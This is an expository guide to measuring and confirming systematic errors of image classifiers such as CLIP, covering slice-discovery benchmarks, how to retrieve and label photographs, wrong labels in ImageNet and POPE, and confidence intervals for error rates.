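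Measuring how often such methods mislead requires knowing all of a classifier's weak subgroups. Plumb and colleagues made this possible with SpotCheck, which uses simple drawings of squares, circles, rectangles and text. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect whether a drawing contained a square, after mislabelling all the training images in one to three chosen subgroups. The trained model was right about 99% of the time outside these subgroups and almost never inside them.

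Researchers built 100 test cases with errors planted in subgroups of images, and let each of four methods return up to ten groups of images. A returned group counted as correct if at least 80% of its images belonged to a single planted subgroup. A planted subgroup counted as found if the correct groups together covered at least 80% of it. The researchers then planted errors in models trained on MS-COCO photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

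| Method | Planted subgroups found, drawings | False discoveries, drawings | Planted subgroups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

These false discovery rates are probably underestimates. Plumb and colleagues left out the cases in which a method found nothing. In the other cases, they stopped counting down each list once they reached the last subgroup that the method had found. The planted errors were also unusually easy to see, because accuracy fell from 99% to almost zero. However, some of the groups counted as false discoveries mixed two planted subgroups, so the model did fail on their images.

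No false discovery rate is available for photographs, because a model trained on them has natural weaknesses that nobody has listed, and a reported group that matches no planted error may still be a real error. The methods found a much smaller share of the planted subgroups on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. When a model had several weak subgroups instead of one, all four methods did worse, and their false discoveries on the drawings increased.

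### What people conclude from a group

A group of images becomes a candidate error only when somebody describes it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are right. They trained a ResNet-18 on MS-COCO without planting any errors and chose five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups of images, and a further 20 were random samples of the model's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students looked at the top 20 images in each group they were given and described where the model seemed to fail. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

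The researchers then searched the test images for others that fitted each description, and found at least 15 such images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same class.

Only 51% of the testable descriptions were correct, with 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. The difference between Domino and the random mistakes was the only statistically significant one. The 44 descriptions with too few matching images to test may have been the ones about rare subgroups, which matter most here. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on planted errors, so a method that recovers planted errors well may not help people describe natural ones correctly.

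The students also marked which of the 20 images matched their description. The number of matching images had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06), so a clear theme is not evidence that a candidate error is real. When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest the same reason as in the zebra example, that these methods tend to select the mistakes within a group.

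All three students gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of these groups. For another 30%, they gave three different descriptions. A tester can therefore ask two or three people to describe each group separately, then test every description on other images.

Neither study tested a zero-shot CLIP classifier. Domino used CLIP only for embeddings, and Johnson and colleagues used it only to help find images. The percentages may be quite different for CLIP's errors, but selecting mistakes biases the results in the same way for any classifier. For example, the component search of Dreyer and colleagues keeps only images that match a wrong class well, so the images it keeps for a flagged component can't show how often CLIP classifies similar images correctly.

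### Building a test into the search

Some newer methods start with an explicit hypothesis and test it on all the available images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that detect or outline objects, not for CLIP. A language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", from general knowledge and captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object in the dataset fits the condition. The score is the probability of "yes" when the only allowed answers are "yes" and "no".

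GH-ESD tests whether errors become more frequent as the score rises, rather than whether the error rate exceeds a threshold. The program takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line to score and error in a window that slides along the list. It keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window is above 0.2. "Suitcases that will not close" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and severe occlusion by trees had too few examples to decide.

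Zhang and colleagues compared the results of GH-ESD and HiBug2 with 21 groups of detection errors that experts had defined. GH-ESD reported 102 groups, of which 74% matched one of the experts' groups, and it found 90% of the experts' groups. HiBug2 reported 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and it found 71% of the experts' groups. Writing whole hypotheses, as GH-ESD does, thus gave a much shorter and more accurate list, although about a quarter of the groups on it matched none of the experts' groups.

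The 74% may also be optimistic. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the experts' groups, which removed the scattered errors that could make a false hypothesis look true. The language model that judged the matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

Taking the steepest of many slopes can again produce errors that are due to chance. In a window of five objects whose scores are 0.01 apart, errors on only the two highest-scoring objects give a slope of 30, far above the threshold of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version based on rank correlation, which requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It performed about as well as the slopes, and its results remained stable when they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The rank-correlation version is easier to defend when a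 search tests many hypotheses.

Both versions can miss a complete failure. If a classifier mislabels every stone arch bridge, the error rate is 100% whether the score is 0.6 or 0.99, so there is no trend to find. Anyone who adapts the method to CLIP should therefore also check the error rate among the images that best fit the description.

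## Finding real photographs that match a suspected error

If a candidate error survives these checks, the next step is to find real photographs to test it on. People often skip this step. In *VibE*, Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who analyse the errors of computer vision models at a technology company. The engineers looked at the images a model got wrong and formed hypotheses about the cause, but they seldom tested these hypotheses and often went straight to changing the model or the data.

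Finding the photographs takes some care, because a badly chosen query can produce almost any error rate.

### How to build a confirmation set

1. Write down what a photograph must show to belong to the subgroup, without mentioning CLIP's wrong answer. For the bridges, this could be "a bridge with at least one stone arch, with the arch in view".
2. Turn the description into several queries, and decide in advance how many results to take from each.
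3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. Remove photographs that don't fit the description, without looking at CLIP's predictions.
5. Keep all the others, then run the classifier on them.
6. Collect a comparison group in the same way, such as concrete viaducts.
7. Save the images, the queries, the date and the number of photographs removed at each step.

The queries must not contain the wrong answer, because retrieval ranks photographs by similarity to the query. A search for "steel arch bridge" returns the stone bridges that look most like steel ones, and those are the ones CLIP is most likely to get wrong.

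The same photograph often appears on many websites, and if CLIP mislabels it, ten copies count as ten errors. In DASH, Augustin and colleagues removed near-duplicates with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people, because their collection contained identical images and versions that differed slightly in resolution, viewpoint or cropping. For bridges, it also makes sense to keep only one photograph of each bridge, because a famous one can otherwise dominate the set.

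The fourth and fifth steps keep the tester's expectations from affecting the measured error rate. Suppose the queries return 200 photographs, of which 60 are duplicates and 50 show no stone arch. CLIP mislabels 36 of the remaining 90, or 40%. If the tester can see the predictions and discards 20 correctly labelled bridges, perhaps sincerely believing them untypical, the rate rises to 36 in 70, or 51%.

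The comparison group shows whether the errors are specific to the subgroup or more widespread, a distinction that Yuan and colleagues say is often difficult to make. If CLIP mislabels 40% of the stone arch bridges and 38% of the concrete viaducts, the stone has little effect on the error rate.

### DiG-IN's search for matching photographs

For each of DiG-IN's four candidate errors, Augustin and colleagues sent one text query to a public search service for LAION-5B. In the main text of their paper, they report the same errors on the real images, but their appendix gives a more qualified account:

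| CLIP's wrong label | Query, after "an image of" | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "Steel arch bridge" | "an arch bridge" | Many images with the error |
| "Wooden spoon" | "a spoon on a wooden table" | Many images with the error |
| "Waffle iron" | "a waffle" | Some kinds of waffle also got a high probability from the ConvNeXt |
| "Space bar" | "a bar in space" | Only a few images that fit the pattern |

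The search showed that CLIP makes the bridge and spoon errors on real images that haven't been optimised, so Stable Diffusion and DiG-IN can't be the only cause.

Augustin and colleagues didn't establish how often CLIP makes these errors, because they don't report how many images they looked at or how many CLIP labelled correctly. Even a rare error can have many examples in a collection of several billion images. If LAION-5B contained 100,000 photographs of stone arch bridges and CLIP got only 2% of them wrong, there would still be 2,000 examples to find.

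The queries also share words with the wrong labels. "Arch bridge" is two of the three words in "steel arch bridge", so the search favours images that CLIP places close to the wrong class. It will also return many actual steel bridges, which somebody has to remove. The query "an old stone bridge" would have reduced both problems.

The waffle photographs that the ConvNeXt also misclassified belong in a confirmation set, since they are still false positives for CLIP. The comparison classifier's predictions should not affect which photographs are included.

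### Why a shortage of photographs settles nothing

There are too few matches for "space bar" to tell whether this error is real. The error rate is the share of matching photographs that CLIP gets wrong, and CLIP could mislabel all of them or hardly any, however rare they are.

A search may return few matches because such images are rare in the world, because they are rare in this collection, or because the query missed them. For example, DiG-IN generated the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. The query "a bar in space" describes that image poorly, since it fits a cocktail bar on a space station at least as well. A query such as "the words space bar on a picture of stars" might have found more matches.

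Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that DASH has the same problem. Even a collection of billions of images contains very few of some kinds. If one of these misleads the model, there may not be enough similar images for the error to count as systematic.

An error matters less when the subgroup it affects is rare. If one photograph in a million shows the subgroup, even an error rate of 100% will rarely affect anyone who classifies ordinary photographs. But as Metzen and colleagues point out, a subgroup that was very rare in the original data can suddenly become common when someone uses the classifier in a new setting. For example, space-themed pictures of words may be rare on the web but common in a poster shop's catalogue.

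When a search finds too few photographs, the tester can try other wordings and other collections, and then stage new photographs. For example, the tester can print "space bar" on a picture of the night sky, hang it on a wall and photograph it. This would show whether CLIP makes the error on a real photograph, but not how often such photographs occur. If none of this is practical, the candidate error should stay on the list as untested.

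### Sixteen minivans in the snow

Metzen and colleagues found 16 photographs of orange minivans in snowy forests by using CLIP to search LAION-5B for matches to the full prompt, then filtering the results by hand. Their supervised classifiers labelled 6 to 8 of the 16 "snowplow". Even ConvNeXt-B got 6 wrong, or 38%, compared with 1% of the generated images. This gap has several possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate.

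The generated images may show minivans too clearly. Metzen and colleagues gave the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt so that the vehicle would appear reliably, which may also have made it more prominent than in a typical photograph. A real van in a forest in winter may be half covered in snow, partly hidden or far away. Wiles and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their classifier did much better on generated flies and crayfish than on real ones.

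Retrieval may also have selected extreme cases. The best matches among billions of images are likely to be very orange and very snowy, perhaps more so than the images generated from the same prompt. If these properties cause the classifier to predict a snowplow, the error rate will be higher on the best matches than on ordinary photographs that fit the description.

Some of the labels may also be debatable. Orange vehicles on snowy roads often belong to road maintenance crews, and a van with a plough or a salt spreader is not clearly a "minivan". Metzen and colleagues say they filtered the photographs manually, but they don't say what rule they used or whether the person filtering could see the predictions.

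A comparison group of 16 photographs of minivans in other settings, retrieved and filtered in the same way, could have shown how many errors came from using photographs of this kind at all.

A low error rate on generated images of a subgroup doesn't rule out errors on photographs of it. In the search on generated images, ConvNeXt-B's strongest confusion with "snowplow" was on huge purple minivans seen from the front in a snowy field, with a median probability of only 0.129. Someone who tested ConvNeXt-B alone would have had little reason to look for photographs of small orange minivans. Generated images can also suggest errors that don't appear on photographs, as Wiles and colleagues found.

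### Using CLIP to find photographs for testing CLIP

Both studies used CLIP to retrieve photographs. This is a moderate concern when the photographs are for testing ConvNeXt-B, but a serious one when they are for testing CLIP, because the same similarities then determine which photographs are included and which count as errors.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Take a collection of stone arch bridges. Suppose that their similarity to the prompt "viaduct" averages 0.27 and their similarity to "steel arch bridge" averages 0.25. Both vary from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 0.02, independently and following a normal distribution. CLIP makes the error whenever the second similarity is the higher one. The error rate then depends on how the tester chooses the photographs:

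| Photographs tested | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All of them | 24% |
| The tenth most similar to "steel arch bridge" | 76% |
| The tenth most similar to "viaduct" | 0.5% |

All three rates describe the same classifier and the same bridges. The real effect is probably smaller, because a clear photograph of a bridge will tend to match both prompts well, so the two similarities are unlikely to be independent. A neutral query such as "an old stone bridge" should distort the result less than either class name. But the direction of that distortion is hard to predict, since nobody knows in advance which of the two class prompts the query's embedding resembles more.

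CLIP retrieval can also miss the worst failures. If CLIP embeds a photograph of a stone bridge so badly that it no longer matches "an old stone bridge", the search will not return it. Using a different CLIP model for the search reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, since models trained in the same way on similar captions are likely to share some weaknesses.

Error rates measured on LAION-5B can be too low, even if the search itself doesn't use CLIP, because LAION used CLIP to filter the collection. LAION took images and their captions from the web and discarded pairs with low CLIP similarity, keeping those with English captions only if they scored above 0.28. If somebody posted a photograph with the caption "stone bridge" and CLIP gave the pair a low score, it may never have entered the collection.

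The model that Augustin and colleagues tested was trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, so it may have seen some of the retrieved photographs and their captions during training. An error on a photograph the model has already seen is, if anything, more striking, but a photograph from another source is a better guide to how the classifier will behave on new photographs.

### Ways around the circularity

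Each of the following sources avoids ranking photographs by CLIP's similarities, and each has a weakness of its own.

| Source | How it selects photographs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder trained only on images | By visual similarity to a few example photographs | The results are only as varied as the examples |
| Keyword search in captions | By the words people wrote | People often leave out what is obvious in the picture |
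| A specialist archive | By a cataloguer's criteria | Documentary photographs may look unlike the user's |
| New photographs | From a list drawn up beforehand | Slow, and usually limited to one region and season |

For stone bridges, the best source is probably a register of historic structures. Experts have recorded each bridge's material, so the tester doesn't have to guess it from the picture. The tester can also draw a random sample from the register to estimate the error rate for all the stone bridges it lists. No such register exists for spoons on wooden tables, but the tester could photograph a useful set in an afternoon with twenty spoons and ten tables, provided that they choose the combinations before looking at any predictions.

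Searching captions by keyword is the easiest option, but it misses many suitable photographs. For example, a search for "stone" won't find a photograph of a stone bridge captioned "the old bridge at sunset". This matters little unless the missing photographs differ from the others in a way that affects CLIP. Web image search is also convenient, but the companies that run it don't fully disclose how they rank results, and the ranking may rely on a model similar to CLIP.

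Every source of photographs has some bias, so it helps to use two that have little in common. If CLIP mislabels 40% of the bridges found by retrieval and 38% of those sampled from a register, the circularity has probably had little effect on the retrieval figure. If it mislabels only 15% of the register sample, the tester should trust the register figure and report both.

### Retrieval guided by a person

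*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, which searches for errors through repeated rounds of retrieval, whereas the studies described so far ran each query once. The user describes a group of images in words, and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching images from LAION-5B. The user labels a small number of the tested model's answers as right or wrong, and can mark images as off-topic. AdaVision then uses these labels to retrieve images closer to the failures. When a group yields nothing new, a language model suggests other descriptions to try.

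Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 users, who found serious errors in models for classification, object detection and captioning. The groups of images they found had failure rates two to three times as high as groups found by methods that automatically cluster a model's errors. This fits with Johnson and colleagues' study, in which students struggled to describe such clusters correctly. AdaVision users start from a description and immediately see whether new images support it.

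Each round of an AdaVision search moves towards images that resemble known failures. This makes AdaVision good at finding errors, but it also raises the share of failures whether or not the description is right, so the search results are unsuitable for measuring errors. After a few rounds of searching for "stone arch bridges", for example, the user may be looking only at narrow stone bridges photographed from below.

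Measuring a failure rate requires a fixed description of the images and a count of successes as well as failures. Gao and colleagues measured it on the first 50 retrieved images that fitted the description, then checked again with Google Images, which doesn't depend on LAION-5B or its CLIP index. Anyone who uses AdaVision on a zero-shot CLIP classifier should give this second check more weight, because the first uses CLIP to select the images that CLIP is tested on.

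### Retrieval on a large scale with an automatic judge

DASH, which tests question-answering models rather than zero-shot CLIP classifiers, leaves the judging to an object detector and can therefore examine hundreds of thousands of photographs. It searches Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. After generating 50 queries for an object, it proceeds in three stages:

1. **Exploration.** DASH retrieves 20 photographs for each query, or 1,000 per object. It discards those in which the detector finds any sign of the object, and keeps those on which the model still answers that the object is there.
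2. **Exploitation.** Each photograph that remains becomes a new query, for which DASH retrieves 50 similar photographs after removing near-duplicates. It applies the same two tests to them.
3. **Clustering.** DASH merges groups whose CLIP embeddings lie close together, since different queries often lead to the same kind of photograph.

The second stage does the most to distinguish a systematic error from an isolated one. The model could mistake beads for a leopard in one photograph by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the same mistake in dozens of different photographs.

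Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT for 380 objects and found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 photographs. The size of the collection helped. A smaller dataset with labelled objects contained plenty of trees, for example, but only baobabs were mistaken for a "sausage". For the object "dam" and one of the LLaVA-NeXT models, written queries led to four clusters of waterfalls and water surfaces, while optimised images led to ten, including orange leaves, cartoon frogs and a park bench.

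DASH rejects a photograph if the detector's confidence that the object is present reaches 0.1. This strict threshold discards some genuine errors to avoid false ones. The detector still misses some objects, but existing labels can miss many more. Augustin and colleagues repeated their manual check on POPE, an older benchmark that relies on the labels of MS-COCO. They looked at the 137 cases in which PaliGemma answered "yes" and the label was "no". The object was visible in 25.5% of these cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. For DASH, the object was visible in 5.2%.

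DASH keeps only the photographs on which the model fails, so its clusters don't provide error rates. A cluster of 50 failures could come from 60 similar photographs or from 5,000. To test a candidate error with DASH, one would also have to keep the photographs that the model got right and report the share of failures among all the photographs without the object.

DASH's results also hint at the circularity described above. Augustin and colleagues tested the photographs on two further models that used the same language model but different image encoders. The version with a CLIP encoder wrongly answered "yes" on 60% of them, and the version with SigLIP on 43%. Part of the difference is because the CLIP version generally answers "yes" more readily. On images that do show the object, it correctly answered "yes" 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the SigLIP version. But DASH had also used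 CLIP to retrieve and group the photographs. It may have collected images that CLIP in particular encodes similarly, and that therefore tend to all mislead a model with a CLIP encoder.

### What happened to LAION-5B

DiG-IN, PromptAttack and AdaVision all used LAION-5B, which is no longer available in its original form. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) described the withdrawal as temporary and noted that its datasets contain links to images on the web rather than the images themselves.

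The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the old collection with lists of known illegal material from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remain. Of the two versions, "research" leaves out 1.1% of the original collection and "research-safe" leaves out 3.0%, including most sexual content. Users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions to get access. LAION urges everyone who still has the old collection to switch.

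DiG-IN used the public search service when the service still searched the original LAION-5B. LAION later reported that it had taken down all known accessible copies of that dataset and of anything derived from it, presumably including any search index. It is unclear whether the public can still use the service or a successor, so a new study should not depend on it.

Researchers can instead build their own index of Re-LAION-5B with free software, as Augustin and colleagues did for DASH. Indexing all 5.5 billion images is a large undertaking, but testing one suspected error doesn't require it. Researchers can search the captions for words such as "stone" and "bridge", download only the matching images, and sort them by hand or with an encoder other than CLIP. This takes few resources and avoids ranking by CLIP, although the collection itself was originally filtered with CLIP.

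Some of the links will be dead, and the image at a working link may have changed since LAION recorded it. Another researcher who follows the same links a year later may get a different set, which is a good reason to save every photograph in the confirmation set, as far as copyright allows.

The age of Re-LAION-5B is an advantage because the collection should contain few convincing generated images. It adds nothing to the original LAION-5B, which LAION assembled from web pages collected up to September 2022, when such images had only just begun to spread. A web search today for an old stone bridge may return generated pictures, and if these get into the confirmation set, the tester is again measuring errors on generated images.

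## Labelling the photographs and estimating the error rate

People have to decide what each photograph in a confirmation set shows before they can count CLIP's errors on it. This is hard because a suggested answer easily influences them, and many photographs have several correct labels or none.

### What labellers should see and record

Labellers should not see CLIP's prediction. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to describe pedestrians in driving and railway scenes. In computer-generated scenes, where the simulator records what each pedestrian is wearing, CLIP named the right shirt colour 45% of the time. For real photographs, two people looked at CLIP's answers and judged them plausible 78% of the time in one small set and 66% in another. CLIP may really do better on photographs, but Gannamaneni and colleagues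 suspect that the observers were also more lenient.

Asking about one label at a time causes a similar problem. ImageNet's labellers saw a photograph with a single class name and decided whether the class was present. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) show a feather boa labelled "quill", which seems plausible if you don't know that "feather boa" is also a class. They therefore showed labellers up to eight candidate classes at once. For the stone bridges, the list could be "viaduct", "steel arch bridge", "suspension bridge" and "pier". The list should be the same for every photograph, or labellers may guess which name came from CLIP.

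Each labeller should record whether the photograph has the property that defines the subgroup, such as a stone arch, and separately record which classes fit the photograph. Photographs with the property belong in the set, and CLIP is wrong on one of them if its answer is not among the classes that fit. A labeller who answers both questions at once can easily start treating every stone bridge as a viaduct.

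Labellers also need to be able to choose several classes, "none of these" or "unsure". Beyer and colleagues told theirs to answer "yes" or "no" for a class only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They included the options "None of ImageNet classes" and "Not sure", and asked labellers to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

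Two or three people should label every photograph independently and discuss their disagreements afterwards. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) used a panel of five, who voted first and then discussed every image they disagreed on. Often, one member had noticed something that the other four had missed. Beyer and colleagues had too many images to discuss, so they used a statistical method that estimates how often each labeller is wrong. This worked somewhat better than a majority vote.

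The labelling rules need a trial, which a tester can run on 20 or 30 photographs that won't be in the confirmation set. Volkov and colleagues thought they knew ImageNet's problems well enough to write the guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly as labellers came across new cases. If a rule changes after the trial, the labellers have to recheck every photograph it affects.

### Applying the rules to the stone bridge and the waffle

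Suppose that a confirmation set contains 90 photographs of stone arch bridges and that CLIP labels 36 of them "steel arch bridge". The labellers' answers might look like this:

| Labellers' answer | Photographs | Labelled "steel arch bridge" by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "Viaduct" fits | 60 | 21 |
| None of the classes fits | 20 | 12 |
| Unsure whether "viaduct" fits | 10 | 3 |

All 36 "steel arch bridge" answers are false positives, a rate of 40%, because the photographs show stone bridges. That rate doesn't depend on the meaning of "viaduct", but the miss rate for "viaduct" does. The miss rate is 35% (21 of 60) without the unsure cases and 34% (24 of 70) if they all count as viaducts. The unsure cases hardly matter here because the two miss rates are so close. If the two were far apart, the tester would have to report both.

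Vasudevan and colleagues decided what a class covers by looking at ImageNet's validation images of the class instead of a dictionary. A tester could do the same with the fifty viaduct images. If several of them show a single stone arch, "viaduct" covers such bridges. Mixed constructions also need a rule. If a steel arch stands on stone piers, "steel arch bridge" fits and CLIP is right.

ImageNet has no class for waffles, but it does have "plate" and "strawberry". A photograph of a waffle on a plate with strawberries therefore has two correct labels, and a classifier that answers "waffle iron" misses both. If the waffle is lying in an open waffle iron, "waffle iron" is correct. Labellers who choose "none of these" from a short list should therefore check the full list too. The tester can then count photographs that have a correct label on the full list separately from those that have none,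 where CLIP is forced to choose a wrong one.

"Space bar" is difficult to label because a space bar is part of a keyboard, which is also a class. Volkov and colleagues had their labellers record both, so "space bar" is a correct answer for any photograph in which a keyboard is clearly visible.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in existing test sets

Using photographs that already have labels would be easier, but many of these labels are wrong. Beyer and colleagues collected label proposals from several models and asked people to check the 24,889 ImageNet validation images on which the models didn't all agree with the original label. They found no acceptable label for 3,163 of the 50,000 validation images. For 90% of the rest, the new labels included the original one.

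Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none. Earlier studies put the share of images with several labels between 11.0% and 21.6%. Some of them covered only part of the validation set; *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes samples of 40% and 20%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to more exhaustive labelling, so the measured share depends partly on how thoroughly annotators check each image.

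Labels in newer test sets with the same classes are no more reliable. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 labels are wrong in ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs built by closely following the original procedure.

Wrong labels also affect some classifiers more than others. With the new labels, the accuracy of a zero-shot SigLIP 2 model rose from 85.8% to 88.4%, while that of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, hardly changed. Classifiers trained on ImageNet can learn patterns in its labelling, such as which label is used when several are correct. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, yet two trained classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. Comparing CLIP with a classifier such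 as ConvNeXt-B on the original labels will therefore tend to make CLIP look worse than it is.

Tests of vision-language models have similar faults. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the 500 photographs in POPE, the benchmark based on MS-COCO's labels, with two people agreeing on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question about an object:

| POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
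| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar objects, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle". The wrong "no" labels came from objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 models tested, and InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on the benchmark's main measure.

### How a wrong label passes for a model error

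One ImageNet photograph in Volkov and colleagues' study is labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge. A classifier that answers "suspension bridge" is right, but a test that uses the original label counts the answer as an error. If many similar photographs are mislabelled in the same way, the result looks like a systematic error in the classifier.

Even a few wrong labels can account for most of the apparent errors of a good classifier. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that the classifier's true error rate is 2%, or 20 photographs. It will be right on about 49 of the 50 photographs with a wrong label, and all 49 will count as errors. With the 20 real errors, that makes 69 apparent errors, 71% of which are correct answers.

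Vasudevan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet images. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct, the right answer was unclear, or the original label was wrong. But the reviewers could see the model's answer and its confidence, which may have made them lenient. They also didn't look for images where the model's answer matched a wrong label, so their corrections could hardly lower its accuracy.

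Of the 378 mistakes that remained, the panel considered 40.7% obvious to anyone who understands the classes. So label faults don't explain everything.

The share of false alarms can be even higher. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a question-answering model needs more than one look at an image. Of 234 single-look answers that were wrong under POPE's labels, 137 were right under RePOPE's corrected labels, 41 were left out as ambiguous, and the remaining 56 (24%) were still wrong.

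If labellers recheck CLIP's apparent errors, they should therefore also recheck a random sample of its apparent successes, without knowing which are which.

The 14% figure for viaducts needs such a check because Augustin and colleagues don't report relabelling the images. Some viaducts have steel arches, and CLIP's answer would be right for those. There are only seven images, so anyone with a copy of ImageNet could check them in a few minutes.

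### Checking an automatic labeller

A model can label thousands of photographs, but its mistakes distort CLIP's measured error rate, so somebody has to measure those mistakes too. In Gannamaneni and colleagues' study, CLIP named the right trouser colour for only 17% of the 19,090 computer-generated pedestrians and for about half of those in real photographs. It often gave the same colour for the shirt and the trousers, apparently because it responded to the dominant colour in the picture.

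When a property is rare, overall accuracy can be high even if most of the positive labels are wrong. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, CLIP was 93% accurate at deciding whether a person was bald, but only 19% of the people it labelled bald were bald. The check should therefore cover both precision, the share of photographs labelled with a property that have it, and recall, the share of photographs with the property that are labelled with it. In the computer-generated scenes, green trousers had a precision of 7% and a recall of 79%, while blue trousers had a precision of 91% and a recall of 6%.

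CLIP is a poor choice for labelling photographs used to test CLIP, because the same weakness can affect both the label and the prediction. Multimodal language models are an alternative, but their labels also need checking. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained labellers. When the labellers looked again, they accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases.

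A tester can correct for the labeller's mistakes by having people check a random sample of its results. Suppose that an automatic labeller reports 200 CLIP errors in 1,000 photographs. People check 100 of these and confirm 70. They also check 100 of the other 800 photographs and find 2 errors that the labeller missed. The corrected estimate is

200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.02 = 156 errors,

or 15.6% instead of 20%. The number of missed errors is the less certain part, because it extrapolates from two photographs to 800.

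### Putting an interval around the error rate

An error rate from a small set of photographs is only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. If one repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small sets, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With k errors in n photographs, p = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

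[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The table applies it to three results from real photographs and to an invented set of 16 without any errors.

| Result | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP: 7 of 50 viaducts labelled "steel arch bridge" | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| ConvNeXt-B: 6 of 16 minivans labelled "snowplow" | 38% | 18% to 61% |
| VGG16: 8 of 16 minivans labelled "snowplow" | 50% | 28% to 72% |
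| Invented: 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% to 19% |

Sixteen photographs can reveal a common error, but they are too few to measure its rate precisely or rule it out. Even if CLIP makes no errors on the sixteen, the true error rate could be almost one in five.

The interval accounts only for chance in which photographs ended up in the set, not for wrong labels or a biased search. A larger set from the same biased search would give a narrower interval around the same wrong value. The viaduct count avoids one source of bias because Augustin and colleagues found the bridge error by generating images, so they did not choose these fifty photographs for being misclassified by CLIP.

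### Comparing with a control group

The control group consists of photographs of ordinary viaducts built of other materials, collected in the same way as the photographs of stone viaducts. Its error rate is the normal rate for the class. Labellers should see both groups mixed in random order.

Suppose that CLIP makes 30 errors on 100 stone viaducts and 10 on 100 other viaducts. With p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of photographs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

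(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

This gives a difference of 20 points, plus or minus 10.7, or about 9 to 31 points. With 6 errors in 20 against 2 in 20, the two error rates would be unchanged, but the interval would run from −4 to 44 points, so there might be no difference.

The verdict also depends on how large a difference the tester requires. With a margin of ten points, as Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the error is confirmed if the whole interval lies above ten points and is a false discovery if the whole interval lies below. An interval of 9 to 31 points includes ten, so the result is undecided. With 60 errors in 200 compared with 20 in 200, the interval would be about 12 to 28 points, which would confirm the error.

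A tester who keeps adding photographs until the interval clears the margin will sometimes stop on a result that is due to chance, so it is better to fix the number in advance. If the true error rates are 30% and 10%, about 60 photographs in each group give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. Rates of 20% and 10% require about 200 in each group, and rates of 15% and 10% require about 680. More are needed if the whole interval must lie above ten points rather than zero. Anyone who tests several candidate errors must also correct for the number of tests.

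Error rates aren't enough to confirm a systematic error if the labellers were often unsure of the right answer. If people can't agree on the labels for a subgroup, it doesn't meet the definition of a systematic error, however much its error rate differs from the control group's.

### What the rate means for a user

An error rate on retrieved photographs shows that CLIP makes the mistake on real images and estimates how often it does so on images like those the search returned. A user may encounter the mistake more or less often, depending on what their own photographs show.

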